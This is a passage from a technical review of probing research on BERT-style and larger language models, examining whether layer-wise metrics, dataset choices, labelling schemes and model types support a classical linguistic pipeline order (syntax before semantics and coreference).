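A probe on layer 0 has no context, so it gets most of the usual tags right and most of the unusual ones wrong. At layer 1, a neighbouring word can be enough to identify an unusual tag, as the article is in "a walk". Accuracy can therefore rise much more at layer 1 for the unusual tags than for the usual ones. Accuracy on the unusual tags keeps improving by smaller amounts for several layers, so it peaks later even though its largest gain comes earlier.

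Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features which help the probe most must be surprisingly shallow. Another experiment in Kunz's thesis supports this. A probe could identify more than half of the directly neighbouring words exactly from BERT's vector for a single word. A probe can learn to tag a word from its neighbours, whether or not BERT represents parts of speech. The jump at layer 1 may therefore show only that attention has added information about the neighbours to each word's vector. This weakens the comparison with a pipeline, where the tagger adds the tags themselves rather than information from which a probe could learn to predict them.

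The reversal may also come partly from the way the shares are calculated. Suppose that all the real gain on both kinds of tag comes at layer 1, with 1.5 points for usual tags and 10 for unusual ones. Suppose also that chance adds 0.2 points at each of five higher layers and lowers the score at the others. The formula counts the five chance gains, worth 1 point in total, and ignores the losses. Layer 1's share is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, for usual tags and 10/11, or 91%, for unusual ones. Using ten seeds reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, because every probe for a language uses the same sentences. There are fewer unusual tags, so their scores are probably noisier, which would make the bias smaller than in this example.

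### The first three layers in seven models

The layer with the largest gain is a coarse measure, since two tasks can both gain most at layer 2 but differ in how much of their gain comes from later layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore added up the shares of the gain from the lowest layers. On average, layer 1 provides 23.5% of the gain for usual tags, 35.4% for unusual tags, 19.8% for parents and 15.7% for grandparents. Layers 1 and 2 together provide 54.0%, 61.8%, 47.3% and 40.3%, respectively.

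The next table gives the share from the first three layers, in percent.

| Model | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| English | 83.3 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 56.8 |
| Finnish | 76.3 | 84.3 | 74.4 | 68.3 |
| German | 46.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 51.8 |
| Hebrew | 97.2 | 89.7 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| Swedish | 58.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 | 66.6 |
| Turkish | 80.2 | 52.0 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
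| **Average** | **75.7** | **76.5** | **67.1** | **61.5** |

With this measure, parents come before grandparents on average. This makes sense because a grandparent is two links away in the tree, so the probe may keep improving into later layers even if its largest single gain comes just as early. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider this order confirmed "in the vast majority" of cases. It holds in four of the seven models after layer 1, six after layer 2 and five after layer 3, which is not a strong tendency with so few models.

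Hebrew is the largest exception, but it is probably weak evidence about syntax. The Hebrew model's accuracy on parents and grandparents never rises more than about two points above layer 0, so the shares are fractions of a gain hardly larger than the noise. Without Hebrew, the average share from the first three layers is 73.7% for parents and 63.2% for grandparents, a clearer difference than in the table.

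The reversal of the first pair is much less secure. Unusual tags lead by 11.9 points after layer 1 but by only 0.8 after layer 3. By then, the usual tags are ahead in four of the seven models, as Kunz and Kuhlmann originally expected. The safest conclusion is that unusual tags start earlier, not that BERT as a whole processes them before the usual ones.

Individual models also differ a lot on the other metrics. With global conditional gain, the usual tags peak at layer 11 in Swedish and layer 3 in Turkish, while the unusual tags peak at layer 6 in Swedish and layer 11 in Turkish. Without the Turkish model, the average order in that row would reverse, with the usual tags at layer 8.0 and the unusual ones at layer 7.0. Because the seven models differ in their training texts and some training details as well as in language, Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute these differences to grammar. They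 suggest training parallel models that differ in only one of these factors.

### Skipped layers and lost information

Kunz and Kuhlmann designed the local metrics on the assumption that gains build on each other from layer to layer, but they acknowledge that residual connections can let information skip layers. If the readability of that information rose and fell strongly as a result, as in the example with four layers, the local gains would be harder to interpret. The shares also ignore losses. A layer that adds five points gets the same credit whether it destroys ten or none. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest measuring losses by running the local metrics in reverse order, which for the conditional version gives exactly the second bracket in the split above.

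Another limitation is that the largest local gain will often come at layer 1 or soon after, because context first arrives there. The metric can therefore show that shallow context helps a lot, but it is poor at separating tasks by depth. The shares separate them better, and across the two pairs they even fit the pipeline. After one, two or three layers, the average share is higher for both kinds of tag than for parents or grandparents. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann compare only the tasks within each pair, because predicting a part of speech is so different from predicting a position in the sentence.

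Neither pair tests the order of the main pipeline stages, because usual and unusual tags both belong to the first stage, and parents and grandparents both belong to syntax. Hewitt and colleagues' tasks include entities and sentiment, but not semantic roles or coreference. These experiments therefore don't show whether the wide gap that Tenney and colleagues found between semantic roles and coreference would remain if layers were scored by local or conditional gains.

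## Can the choice of examples and labels reorder the tasks?

Tenney and colleagues used one set of examples and one set of labels for each task. Changing either can move a task to a different depth, even when the model, the probe and the formula stay the same.

### Context length as a mediator

Slobodkin and colleagues studied the effect of context length, the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make a prediction. For an entity, these are the tokens in its name. For a dependency, they run from the first of the two words to the second. In "The concert caused a major stir", the dependency between "major" and "stir" has a context length of two, and the one between "caused" and "stir" has four. For coreference, the context can be dozens of tokens long, because a pronoun may be far from the name it refers to.

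A task may therefore look deep because its examples are long, not because of the linguistic property it tests. Statisticians call a factor like example length a mediator. Suppose one delivery firm takes longer on average than another because most of its customers live far away, rather than because its drivers are slow. Distance is the mediator, because the choice of firm affects the distance and the distance affects the time.

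To separate the two explanations, Slobodkin and colleagues calculated expected layers for BERT-base on seven of the eight edge-probing tasks, all except part of speech. They also grouped the test examples by range of context length and compared the tasks within each range.

### Dependencies and entities

Comparing two tasks within length ranges can give the opposite order from comparing them overall. For dependencies and entities, Slobodkin and colleagues found that one task had the lower expected layer in every length range but could have the higher one overall if the lengths were distributed differently.

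This is possible because the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the ranges. If $p_b$ is the share of a task's examples in range $b$, $G_b$ the total gain in accuracy on those examples and $\bar{E}_b$ their expected layer, then

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_b p_b\, G_b\, \bar{E}_b}{\sum_b p_b\, G_b}$$

This holds only approximately when the score is F1 instead of accuracy. The two invented tasks below each have the same total gain on short examples as on long ones, so only the shares matter.

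| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of short | Share of long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 20% | 80% | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 80% | 20% | 4.6 |

Task A scores one layer lower than task B on both short and long examples, but 0.8 layers higher overall because most of its examples are long. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Slobodkin and colleagues remove the influence of length with the natural direct effect, a quantity from causal statistics. It measures how much the expected layer would change on moving from task A to task B if the lengths stayed as they are in A:

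$$\text{NDE}(A \to B) = \sum_b p_b(A)\,\big[\bar{E}_b(B) - \bar{E}_b(A)\big]$$

In the example, this is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, so B is one layer deeper once the lengths are equal. The rest of the overall difference comes from B's shorter examples:

$$\sum_b \bar{E}_b(B)\,\big[p_b(B) - p_b(A)\big] = 4(0.6) + 7(-0.6) = -1.8$$

The two parts add up to −0.8, the overall difference. The direct effect would be the same size if it were calculated with B's lengths, because the gap is one layer in both length ranges. But if A were lower than B on short examples and higher on long ones, the direct effect could change sign depending on whether A's or B's lengths were used. Then only the separate figures for each range would describe the result properly.

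### 196 rankings of seven tasks

Seven tasks have 5,040 conceivable rankings. By changing the distributions of context lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 of them, or about 4%.

A task's overall expected layer is a weighted average of its values for the ranges, so it can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest of those values, as long as every range has a positive gain. The choice of lengths can reverse the order of two tasks if their intervals overlap, but not otherwise.

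The pairs that can swap include dependencies and entities, constituents and semantic roles, and relations and proto-roles, but semantic roles and coreference keep their order. The reversal of constituents and semantic roles, which were 2.75 layers apart in BERT-large, is the most damaging of these results for the pipeline, because if their order depends on the dataset, so does the rule that syntax comes before semantics.

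Still, 196 rankings are far fewer than one would expect if the tasks had no order. In BERT-large, the expected layers fell into a lower group (constituents, entities, dependencies and semantic roles) and a higher one (relations, coreference and proto-roles). If every task in the lower group came before every task in the higher one, but the tasks within each group could come in any order, there would be 24 × 6 = 144 rankings. The three pairs that can swap each belong to a single group, while semantic roles and coreference belong to different ones. A division between early and late tasks would fit the results much better than a strict sequence or no order, though this doesn't prove that BERT-base has the same two groups.

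The number 196 also describes what could happen with deliberately chosen lengths, not how much results differ between ordinary datasets. A corpus in which all the dependencies are long and all the semantic roles are short would be strange. Someone who wants to know when BERT resolves coreference in normal text has no reason to remove the effect of length, since distance is part of what makes coreference hard. The direct effect instead estimates whether coreference would still come late if it covered the same distances as the other tasks. The comparison with a pipeline requires the direct effect, because the stages of a pipeline differ in the kind of analysis they perform and not just in how far apart the words are.

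However, two tasks with equal context lengths may need different amounts of context, because the length of a name is a poor measure of the context needed to label it. In the sentence about the player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the entity is a single word, but a reader needs "smoked" or "playoffs" to tell that Toronto is a team.

Without part-of-speech tagging, the first step of the pipeline order, from parts of speech to constituents, remains untested. A part-of-speech label covers one word, but constituents vary a lot in length, so a dataset with mostly short phrases might close or reverse the small gap between the two tasks in BERT-large.

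### Semantic roles under three labelling schemes

Researchers also choose the labels. Linguists have developed several schemes for annotating who did what to whom, and *A Matter of Framing* compared three of them on the same text. PropBank uses numbered roles, such as Arg0 for the participant most like an agent. VerbNet has about 30 general roles, such as Agent, Recipient and Theme. FrameNet groups words by the type of situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles, so a purchase has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

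The study trained linear probes on a multilingual BERT-base, with 23,900 labelled participants in English and 5,500 in German.

| Scheme | Labels, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, English (%) | Accuracy, German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 10 | 96 | 71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 29 | 94 | 73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 300 | 92 | 59 |

Each probe learned two sets of mixing weights, one for the verb and one for the participant. The participant weights favoured much the same layers as a dependency probe under all three schemes, but the verb weights varied with the scheme. With English PropBank labels, the verb weights favoured the layers used for dependencies, while with VerbNet and FrameNet labels they favoured layers associated with word identity. The layers favoured with VerbNet were somewhat deeper than those with FrameNet, and closer to those for syntax.

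The difference makes sense given how the schemes work. Recognising the verb rules out most of FrameNet's 189 labels, because a label like Buyer applies only to certain verbs. It helps less with PropBank, where almost any verb can have an Arg0. Knowing whether the verb is active or passive is probably more useful there, since that distinguishes "John gave Mary a book" from "Mary was given a book by John".

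German PropBank is a useful check because it has numbered roles like English PropBank, but its annotations were converted from FrameNet's scheme in a way that kept the numbers consistent within each type of situation. Knowing which verbs belong together could therefore help the probe predict the roles. As one would expect from this, the German verb weights differed from the English ones and resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. They are less certain than the English weights because the German data had only 5,500 examples and the probe's accuracy was much lower.

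Tenney and colleagues used PropBank roles, which are the closest to syntax of the three schemes, and this may partly explain why semantic roles come near dependencies in their published order. With FrameNet's labels, a single set of weights for both verb and participant would probably give a lower centre of gravity, even for the same sentences and relationships.

*A Matter of Framing* compared the weights of different tasks using Kullback-Leibler divergence. The verb weights were generally most similar to those of probes for words and dictionary forms, and the participant weights to those for dependencies and parts of speech. The study interprets this as a small pipeline within the task, since older software first worked out the sense of the verb and then labelled its participants. But the weights show only that the two words are most useful to the probe at different layers, not that BERT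 needs the result for the verb before it can process the participant.

The study also used a separate probe for each of the eleven properties that make up semantic proto-roles, such as whether a participant is aware of the action or changes state. The verb weights were still spread out, as in Tenney and colleagues' results, but the participant weights for several properties followed the same pattern as those for dependencies. Most of these properties were typical of agents and tended to occur with grammatical subjects. Proto-roles may therefore have seemed to have no particular depth partly because a single score combined properties with different patterns of weights. The probes for the agent-like properties may also have been detecting subjects.

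The general trend still held. Basic word-level tasks used low layers, and the highest layers were most useful for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The choice of scheme mainly changes where semantic roles fall between the low and high layers.

### Test examples that repeat the training data

A dataset can also contain artefacts, patterns that let a classifier answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets for ten tasks and found that nearly all repeat many training examples in the test set. If "Google" is always an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test set from memory.

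They removed the test examples that a probe could solve this way and compared BERT-base to a copy with random weights. The table gives results for a probe with one hidden layer. The drops are percentages of the original score, and the last two columns show accuracy on the remaining examples, or F1 scores for proto-roles.

| Task | Solvable from memory (%) | Drop, BERT (%) | Drop, random (%) | Remaining score, BERT | Remaining score, random |
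|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98.1 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Constituents | 45.0 | 10.8 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Dependencies | 38.0 | 6.7 | 27.0 | 80.6 | 42.4 |
| Entities | 70.5 | 5.4 | 35.5 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 5.2 | 14.6 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 82.0 | 63.7 |
| Relations | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random network lost more than BERT, and in eight of those it lost more than twice as much. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two labels in the coreference dataset, the random network's drop was 19 points larger than BERT's. Before that, coreference had seemed to be an exception because 78% of its test pairs are labeled "not coreferent".

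They describe the first column as the share of test examples whose span has only one label in the training data. For parts of speech, 98% is hard to believe on that definition, since many common English words can be both nouns and verbs. It would be more plausible as the share of words that had already appeared with the same tag. Either way, the filter removes the examples a probe could label from memory, so a probe that relies on memory is bound to do badly on the rest. BERT's small drop in scores is more informative.

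Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether description length is needed to distinguish a trained model from a random one. In a standard approximation, a probe with $p$ parameters trained on $n$ examples has a complexity term of about $\frac{p}{2}\log n$, whichever model supplies the vectors. But the online code that Voita and Titov used is longer when the probe learns more slowly, and how slowly it learns does depend on the vectors. The filtered accuracies show that there is a simpler way to distinguish the two models, but they don't show that description length measures nothing extra.

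All these results come from BERT's top layer, so they leave open whether the repeated examples affect any task's depth. For the expected layer, there is some reason to think that the effect would be small. Suppose that a probe labels $M$ of $N$ test examples correctly at every layer because it has memorised them. Without those examples, the accuracy at layer $\ell$ becomes

$$S'(\ell) = \frac{N\,S(\ell) - M}{N - M}$$

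Removing $M$ memorised examples from a set of $N$ multiplies every gain from one layer to the next by $N/(N-M)$. This factor cancels in the expected layer, which stays the same. For example, if 60 of 100 examples are memorised and the accuracies at layers 0 to 2 are 70%, 85% and 90%, the expected layer is 1.25. Removing the 60 examples changes the accuracies to 25%, 62.5% and 75%, but the expected layer is still 1.25.

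Real probes won't get every repeated example right at every layer, so the cancellation isn't exact. It is least reliable for part of speech, where the filter would leave only about 4,100 of 212,121 test words. Most of these are probably rare words, names and unusual uses, and context may help with them at different layers than with ordinary words. For relations, the filter removes so little that the expected layer could hardly change.

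The mixing weights depend only on the training data, so filtering the test set can't show whether repeated examples affect them. If a probe can do well by recognising words, training may put more weight on the lower layers, where words are easiest to recognise. Testing this would require removing the repetition from the training data and retraining the probes.

### Words alone and words in sentences

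Even with fixed labels, researchers have to decide what text to give the model. This is a particular problem for general properties of words, such as how pleasant or concrete people find them, because the labels don't belong to any particular sentence. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared three ways of obtaining the vectors for 58 such features in five encoders and five models that process text from left to right.

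The first method gives the model the word alone, the second puts it in the template "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and the third averages the word's vectors over 50 sentences sampled from a large web corpus. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew ten random sets of 4,000 words from a list of 9,966 and trained linear probes to predict the human ratings and reaction times.

They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a feature that a probe predicts on new words. They then subtracted the $R^2$ of a probe trained on shuffled values, which gives a form of selectivity. The table shows average selectivity over all features for three of the models. "Best" uses the best layer for each feature.

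| Model | Text given to the model | First layer | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Word alone | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| BERT-large | Template | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| BERT-large | 50 sentences | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa-large | Word alone | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa-large | Template | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa-large | 50 sentences | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
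| Qwen3-32B | Word alone | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | Template | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 sentences | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Giving the models context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 across all ten models and improved the results for every feature. It also made the curves peak earlier and vary less from layer to layer than they did with isolated words. With context, the curves stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak through much of the network. According to Tikhomirova and Wulff, the choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

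They attribute this to the role of context, but tokenisation may explain part of it. RoBERTa's selectivity at the first layer is 0.32 for isolated words and 0.61 for the template, a large difference for a layer that has so little context. RoBERTa tokenises a word differently when there is a space before it, so a word given alone can break into unfamiliar pieces. BERT's tokeniser doesn't make this distinction, and its scores at the first layer are nearly the same with all three methods. If a model uses its first few layers to combine the pieces of a word, a feature will seem to peak later for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

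The choice of score also affects which layer ranks highest. Tikhomirova and Wulff's shuffled probes had $R^2$ values between −0.58 and −0.01, which is worse than always predicting the average. Selectivity subtracts these negative values from the plain $R^2$, so a layer scores higher if its probe overfits badly on shuffled values. In BERT-large, with 50 sentences per word, the first and last layers both have a selectivity of 0.60, but their plain $R^2$ is 0.46 for the first and 0.53 for the last. Among the encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network for 7% of features by selectivity and for 30% by plain $R^2$.

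To summarise each curve, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of gravity from the amount by which each layer's selectivity exceeds that of the worst layer:

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,(R_\ell - R_{\min})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (R_\ell - R_{\min})}$$

Here $R_\ell$ is the selectivity at layer $\ell$, and the result is a fraction of the network's depth. Subtracting the minimum stops a high but flat curve from shifting the centre towards the middle layers. It also lets small differences between layers determine the result when a curve is nearly flat, as BERT-large's is with 50 sentences.

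Despite these problems, the order of the features was somewhat similar across models. Word frequency and similar properties tended to come early, and emotional and sensory ones later. The average rank correlation between two models' centres was 0.48 for isolated words, 0.54 for the template and 0.65 for the 50 sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff write that every correlation for the 50 sentences exceeds 0.30, but two of their published values, both involving the encoder DeBERTa, are 0.23 and 0.24. The similarity remained when they left out the measures of frequency and of how varied a word's contexts are, which make up 16 of the 58 features and overlap considerably.

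Edge probing labels words in real sentences, so it avoids the choice between isolated words and templates. But researchers must still choose how to turn a span of several tokens into one vector. Tenney and colleagues used a learned weighted average of the tokens, *A Matter of Framing* used only the first piece of a word, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra used a plain average. So centres of gravity from these studies aren't directly comparable, even for the same task and model.

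## Does the order hold in other models and languages?

Most of the evidence for the pipeline order comes from BERT and from English. If the order reflects something about language, and not only how BERT was built, it should also appear in models trained on other tasks or other languages.

### Five tasks in three encoders

Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA, using the 12-layer version of each. ELECTRA's training involves two networks. The first fills in masked tokens, as BERT does, and the second judges whether each token in the result is original or a replacement. Researchers then use the second network as the encoder.

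For five of the edge-probing tasks, Fayyaz and colleagues trained a separate probe on every layer and measured its description length with the online code. This avoids the distortion that vector norms cause in mixing weights. They expressed the results as compression, which is higher when the labels are easier to extract, and used each layer's compression $c^{(\ell)}$ as its weight in a centre of gravity, $\bar{E}_c$.

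The table gives these centres of gravity, calculated from the published compression for each layer, and the layer where compression peaks.

| Task | Centre, BERT | Centre, XLNet | Centre, ELECTRA | Peak, BERT | Peak, XLNet | Peak, ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 6.52 | 6.11 | 6.70 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Entities | 6.55 | 6.02 | 6.36 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 6.32 | 5.98 | 6.36 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
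| Coreference | 6.53 | 6.14 | 6.82 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Relations | 6.62 | 6.42 | 6.65 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The order of the tasks differs between models. For example, entities come after coreference in BERT but well before it in ELECTRA. The most consistent result is that semantic roles come before dependencies in all three models, by both centre and peak, which contradicts the pipeline order.

Dataset size is unlikely to explain this reversal. The dependency data had about 204,000 training labels and the semantic-role data about 599,000. Description length tends to favour the lowest layers when labels are few, so the smaller dataset should, if anything, have made dependencies look shallower. But the two tasks also used texts from different collections, so differences between the examples may still contribute to the reversal.

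As the pipeline predicts, semantic roles come before coreference in every model Fayyaz and colleagues tested. They didn't test parts of speech or constituents, so their results don't show whether the first steps of the order hold.

### Why the centres stay near the middle

BERT's five centres lie within 0.30 layers of each other, while the expected layers for the same tasks in BERT-large span almost five. This difference is large even allowing for BERT-large's 24 layers, and most of it comes from the formula.

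If compression is the same at every layer from 0 to 12, the centre is 6. Suppose instead that compression is 10 at layers 0 to 6 and 12 at layers 7 to 12. The centre is then

$$\frac{10 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 6) + 12 \times (7 + 8 + \dots + 12)}{7 \times 10 + 6 \times 12} = \frac{894}{142} = 6.30$$

All of the improvement comes at layer 7, and yet the centre moves by only 0.30 from where a flat curve would put it.

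How strongly the formula holds the centre near the middle depends on how much a probe can already do with layer 0. Let $X$ be the total compression above the level of layer 0, added up over all layers, and let $\bar{E}_X$ be the centre of gravity of that extra compression alone. In a 12-layer model,

$$\bar{E}_c = \frac{13\,c^{(0)} \cdot 6 + X \cdot \bar{E}_X}{13\,c^{(0)} + X}$$

For coreference in BERT, the first term has 72% of the weight. The extra compression has its centre at 7.91, but the published formula lowers the result to 6.53. For dependencies, the first term has only 50% of the weight, so the formula shifts the centre less towards the middle. This difference makes the centres of different tasks hard to compare.

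$\bar{E}_X$ is a better basis for comparison. Layer 0 is the worst layer for every task and model here, so $\bar{E}_X$ resembles the score that Tikhomirova and Wulff used for word features, which subtracts the worst layer's value. The next table gives $\bar{E}_X$ and the first layer at which compression reaches 90% of its peak. Any drop in compression after the peak does not affect this second score.

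| Task | $\bar{E}_X$, BERT | $\bar{E}_X$, XLNet | $\bar{E}_X$, ELECTRA | 90%, BERT | 90%, XLNet | 90%, ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 7.03 | 6.19 | 7.38 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Entities | 7.30 | 6.08 | 6.87 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Semantic roles | 6.96 | 5.94 | 6.98 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Coreference | 7.91 | 6.54 | 8.27 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Relations | 7.63 | 7.18 | 7.70 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Once the score leaves out layer 0, coreference and relations come after the other three tasks in all three models. In BERT, the gap between semantic roles and coreference grows from 0.21 to 0.95 layers. Dependencies, entities and semantic roles are still close together, and their order varies between models.

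This division into early and late tasks is much the same as the one BERT-large's expected layers suggested, and it now appears in encoders trained on different tasks. The evidence is weaker for relations than for coreference, because the relations dataset is much smaller and its compression never exceeds 3.4. Subtracting layer 0 also gives noise more influence when a curve is nearly flat. This is a particular risk for coreference in XLNet, where compression ranges only from 2.65 to 3.97.

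### Earlier in XLNet, hardly later in ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues focused more on the differences between models than on the order of the tasks. They conclude that XLNet accumulates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, while ELECTRA's knowledge is mainly in the final layers.

The results support the claim about XLNet. Averaged over the five tasks, $\bar{E}_X$ is 6.39 for XLNet and 7.36 for BERT. XLNet reaches 90% of its peak by layer 3 on every task except relations, whereas BERT takes five to seven layers.

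The claim about ELECTRA is too strong, since its average of 7.44 is hardly different from BERT's. Coreference and dependencies come later in ELECTRA, but entities come earlier, and compression peaks between layers 6 and 10 and then falls. When each model uses its best layer, ELECTRA compresses the labels at least slightly better than the other two on every task. The largest difference is on coreference, where ELECTRA scores 5.88, BERT 4.58 and XLNet 3.97. These scores measure how well a model encodes a property, not at what depth.

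Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training tasks explain the pattern. BERT and XLNet have to recover particular tokens from their final vectors, so their last layers may lose some linguistic information in making those tokens easier to recover. ELECTRA only has to detect replaced tokens, which depends more on context. The results on dependencies fit this explanation, with compression falling between the peak and layer 12 by 49% in XLNet, 27% in BERT and 16% in ELECTRA. On coreference, though, compression falls more in ELECTRA than in BERT (19% against 11%).

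XLNet's dependency compression is lower than BERT's at layer 0 (5.01 against 5.99) but higher by layer 1 (9.39 against 8.39). A loss in the top layers can't explain this rapid early gain either. XLNet differs from BERT in both architecture and training task, so these results can't separate their effects.

A lower centre can mean that a model has lost information in its upper layers, even if nothing has improved further down. In the same study, Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models, continuing to train all the weights, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The centres mostly moved to lower layers, and in XLNet the one for dependencies fell from 6.11 to 5.77. Compression for dependencies fell slightly in the lower layers, so they hadn't become easier to extract there. It fell much further at the top, from 7.26 to 3.08 at layer 12, which is worse than at layer 0.

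### A Dutch BERT and a multilingual one

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* tested whether the pipeline order extends to Dutch. The study used BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, and a multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers. The probes labelled Dutch text for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference.

De Vries and colleagues found roughly the classical order in both models and suggested that it is a general feature of models based on BERT. Two models in one language are narrow evidence for that claim, and the study covered only part of the order because it didn't test constituents or semantic roles. Coreference was also much harder for the probes than the other tasks. Their accuracy on it never exceeded 72.9%, so its place in the order is based on probes that got many cases wrong.

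The study used two datasets for parts of speech and two for dependencies. Each pair had equivalent annotations but texts from different genres, and the mixing weights had mostly the same shape on both. This suggests that ordinary variation between datasets may affect the results less than the distributions of example lengths that Slobodkin and colleagues deliberately chose, which produced reversals.

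For every task, the weights peaked at an earlier layer in the multilingual model than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues think this may be because the multilingual model has a large vocabulary and many languages to choose from, so it has to start turning its vectors back into specific tokens sooner. Fayyaz and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for XLNet, but neither explanation has been tested. BERTje and the multilingual model differ in their training texts as well as in their number of languages. Since only one model of each kind was compared, the difference might not apply to monolingual and multilingual models in general.

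BERTje's probes also gave more weight to layer 0 than the multilingual model's did, except on coreference. Many of the multilingual model's word pieces occur in several languages, so a piece on its own is a less reliable clue to a Dutch word's part of speech. Two models can therefore have different centres of gravity because their vocabularies differ, even if their layers process Dutch in the same way.

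These Dutch peaks aren't directly comparable with the centres Tenney and colleagues reported for English. As de Vries and colleagues point out, a centre matches a peak only when the weights have a roughly symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution. A long tail of weight on the lower layers pulls the centre below the peak.

### Parts of speech that follow different curves

De Vries and colleagues then examined a single task, part-of-speech tagging. They trained a probe on each of the 13 layers of both models, counting layer 0, which gave 26 probes. All 26 gave the right tag for 85% of the test words. The team studied the remaining 1,720 words, which at least one probe had tagged incorrectly.

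Among these difficult words, the kind of word made a clear difference:

| Kind of word | How the probe's score changes with depth |
|---|---|
| Closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners | Rises for about six layers, then levels off |
| Nouns and proper nouns | Rises early, then stays fairly stable, with some decline in BERTje |
| Verbs | Keeps improving for more layers than nouns |
| Adjectives and adverbs | Declines in later layers |

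The mistakes also varied by layer. Probes on the lower layers more often mistook proper nouns for pronouns or auxiliary verbs, while those on the upper layers more often mistook nouns for adjectives. A single part-of-speech score averages over these differences, so the layer where it peaks may be too early for verbs and too late for adjectives.

This is fair evidence that parts of speech have no single layer, although the selection of words exaggerates the changes. A word was included if it was mistagged even once in 26 attempts, so some words are probably there because of a chance error by one probe. De Vries and colleagues left six kinds of tag out of these comparisons because their scores fluctuated at random. Depth hardly matters for the 85% of words that every probe tagged correctly, because a probe can identify the tag from the word vector before BERT has added any context.

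Parts of speech can vary in depth and still come before coreference on average, so this variation has a limited effect on the pipeline order. It is a more serious problem for neighbouring steps, because if one part of speech peaks several layers after another, the mixture of words in the test set could change a gap of less than half a layer between parts of speech and constituents.

Evidence from other languages is scattered. Kunz and Kuhlmann probed seven monolingual BERT models and found that accuracy rose first on usual tags in some and on unusual tags in others. Li and Subramani found more consistent results for simpler properties. In six languages, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish, word identity was harder to read in deeper layers, while inflection stayed readable throughout. Neither study tested the sequence from syntax to coreference outside English.

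### The order in larger language models

In October 2025, Li and Subramani released a new version of their paper, retitled *Echoes of BERT*, with a much broader claim. They extended their study to eight tasks and reported that 25 models follow the classical order, with syntax in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations late. They scored depth with both the expected layer and the centre of gravity. If this holds, the order has persisted despite large increases in model size and training data and the move from encoders to models that process text from left to right.

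The claim was soon dropped from the paper's summary. The August 2025 version had covered word identity and inflection, and the 2026 conference version returned to the earlier main title, *Model Internal Sleuthing*. Its abstract again mentions 25 models but only those two properties. Omitting the eight-task result doesn't retract it, and Li and Subramani may simply have wanted a more focused paper, but it would be unwise to treat the result as the paper's settled conclusion.

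The result itself also warrants caution. The three bands don't quite match the original findings, because Tenney and colleagues placed entities before dependencies in BERT-large by both scores. The two scores can also rank the same tasks very differently, so a model could fit the bands by one score and not the other. A general statement about 25 models could leave out many such cases.

Centres of gravity are especially risky to use with newer models. BERT rescales the running sum of its layers' outputs after every step, but most newer models don't, so their vectors can grow much longer with depth and distort the mixing weights.

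Entities could also appear at different depths in two models because one reads only from left to right while the other, like BERT, can use the whole sentence. In the sentence about the player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", a left-to-right model computes the vector for "Toronto" before it reaches "playoffs", so no layer can add that clue to the vector. An edge probe given only the vector for "Toronto" can therefore measure depth only for labels that the preceding words make predictable.

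*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), which compares whole sentences, found that semantics is clearest in the central layers, while syntax remains prominent over a wider range. On this account, the two overlap for much of the model. This is closer to the "stripes" that Niu and colleagues proposed than to a strict sequence, except that semantics is the more concentrated of the two.

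The same study also computed average vectors, called centroids, to represent each sentence's syntax and its meaning, and subtracted one or the other from the sentence's vector. Removing the semantic centroid had no significant effect on the syntactic content, while removing the syntactic centroid had a stronger effect on measures of meaning. A pipeline would produce this asymmetry, since its semantic steps depend on the syntactic ones. But the syntactic centroid might also contain some information about meaning, and subtracting it would then remove both, even if the model doesn't use syntax to work out meaning.

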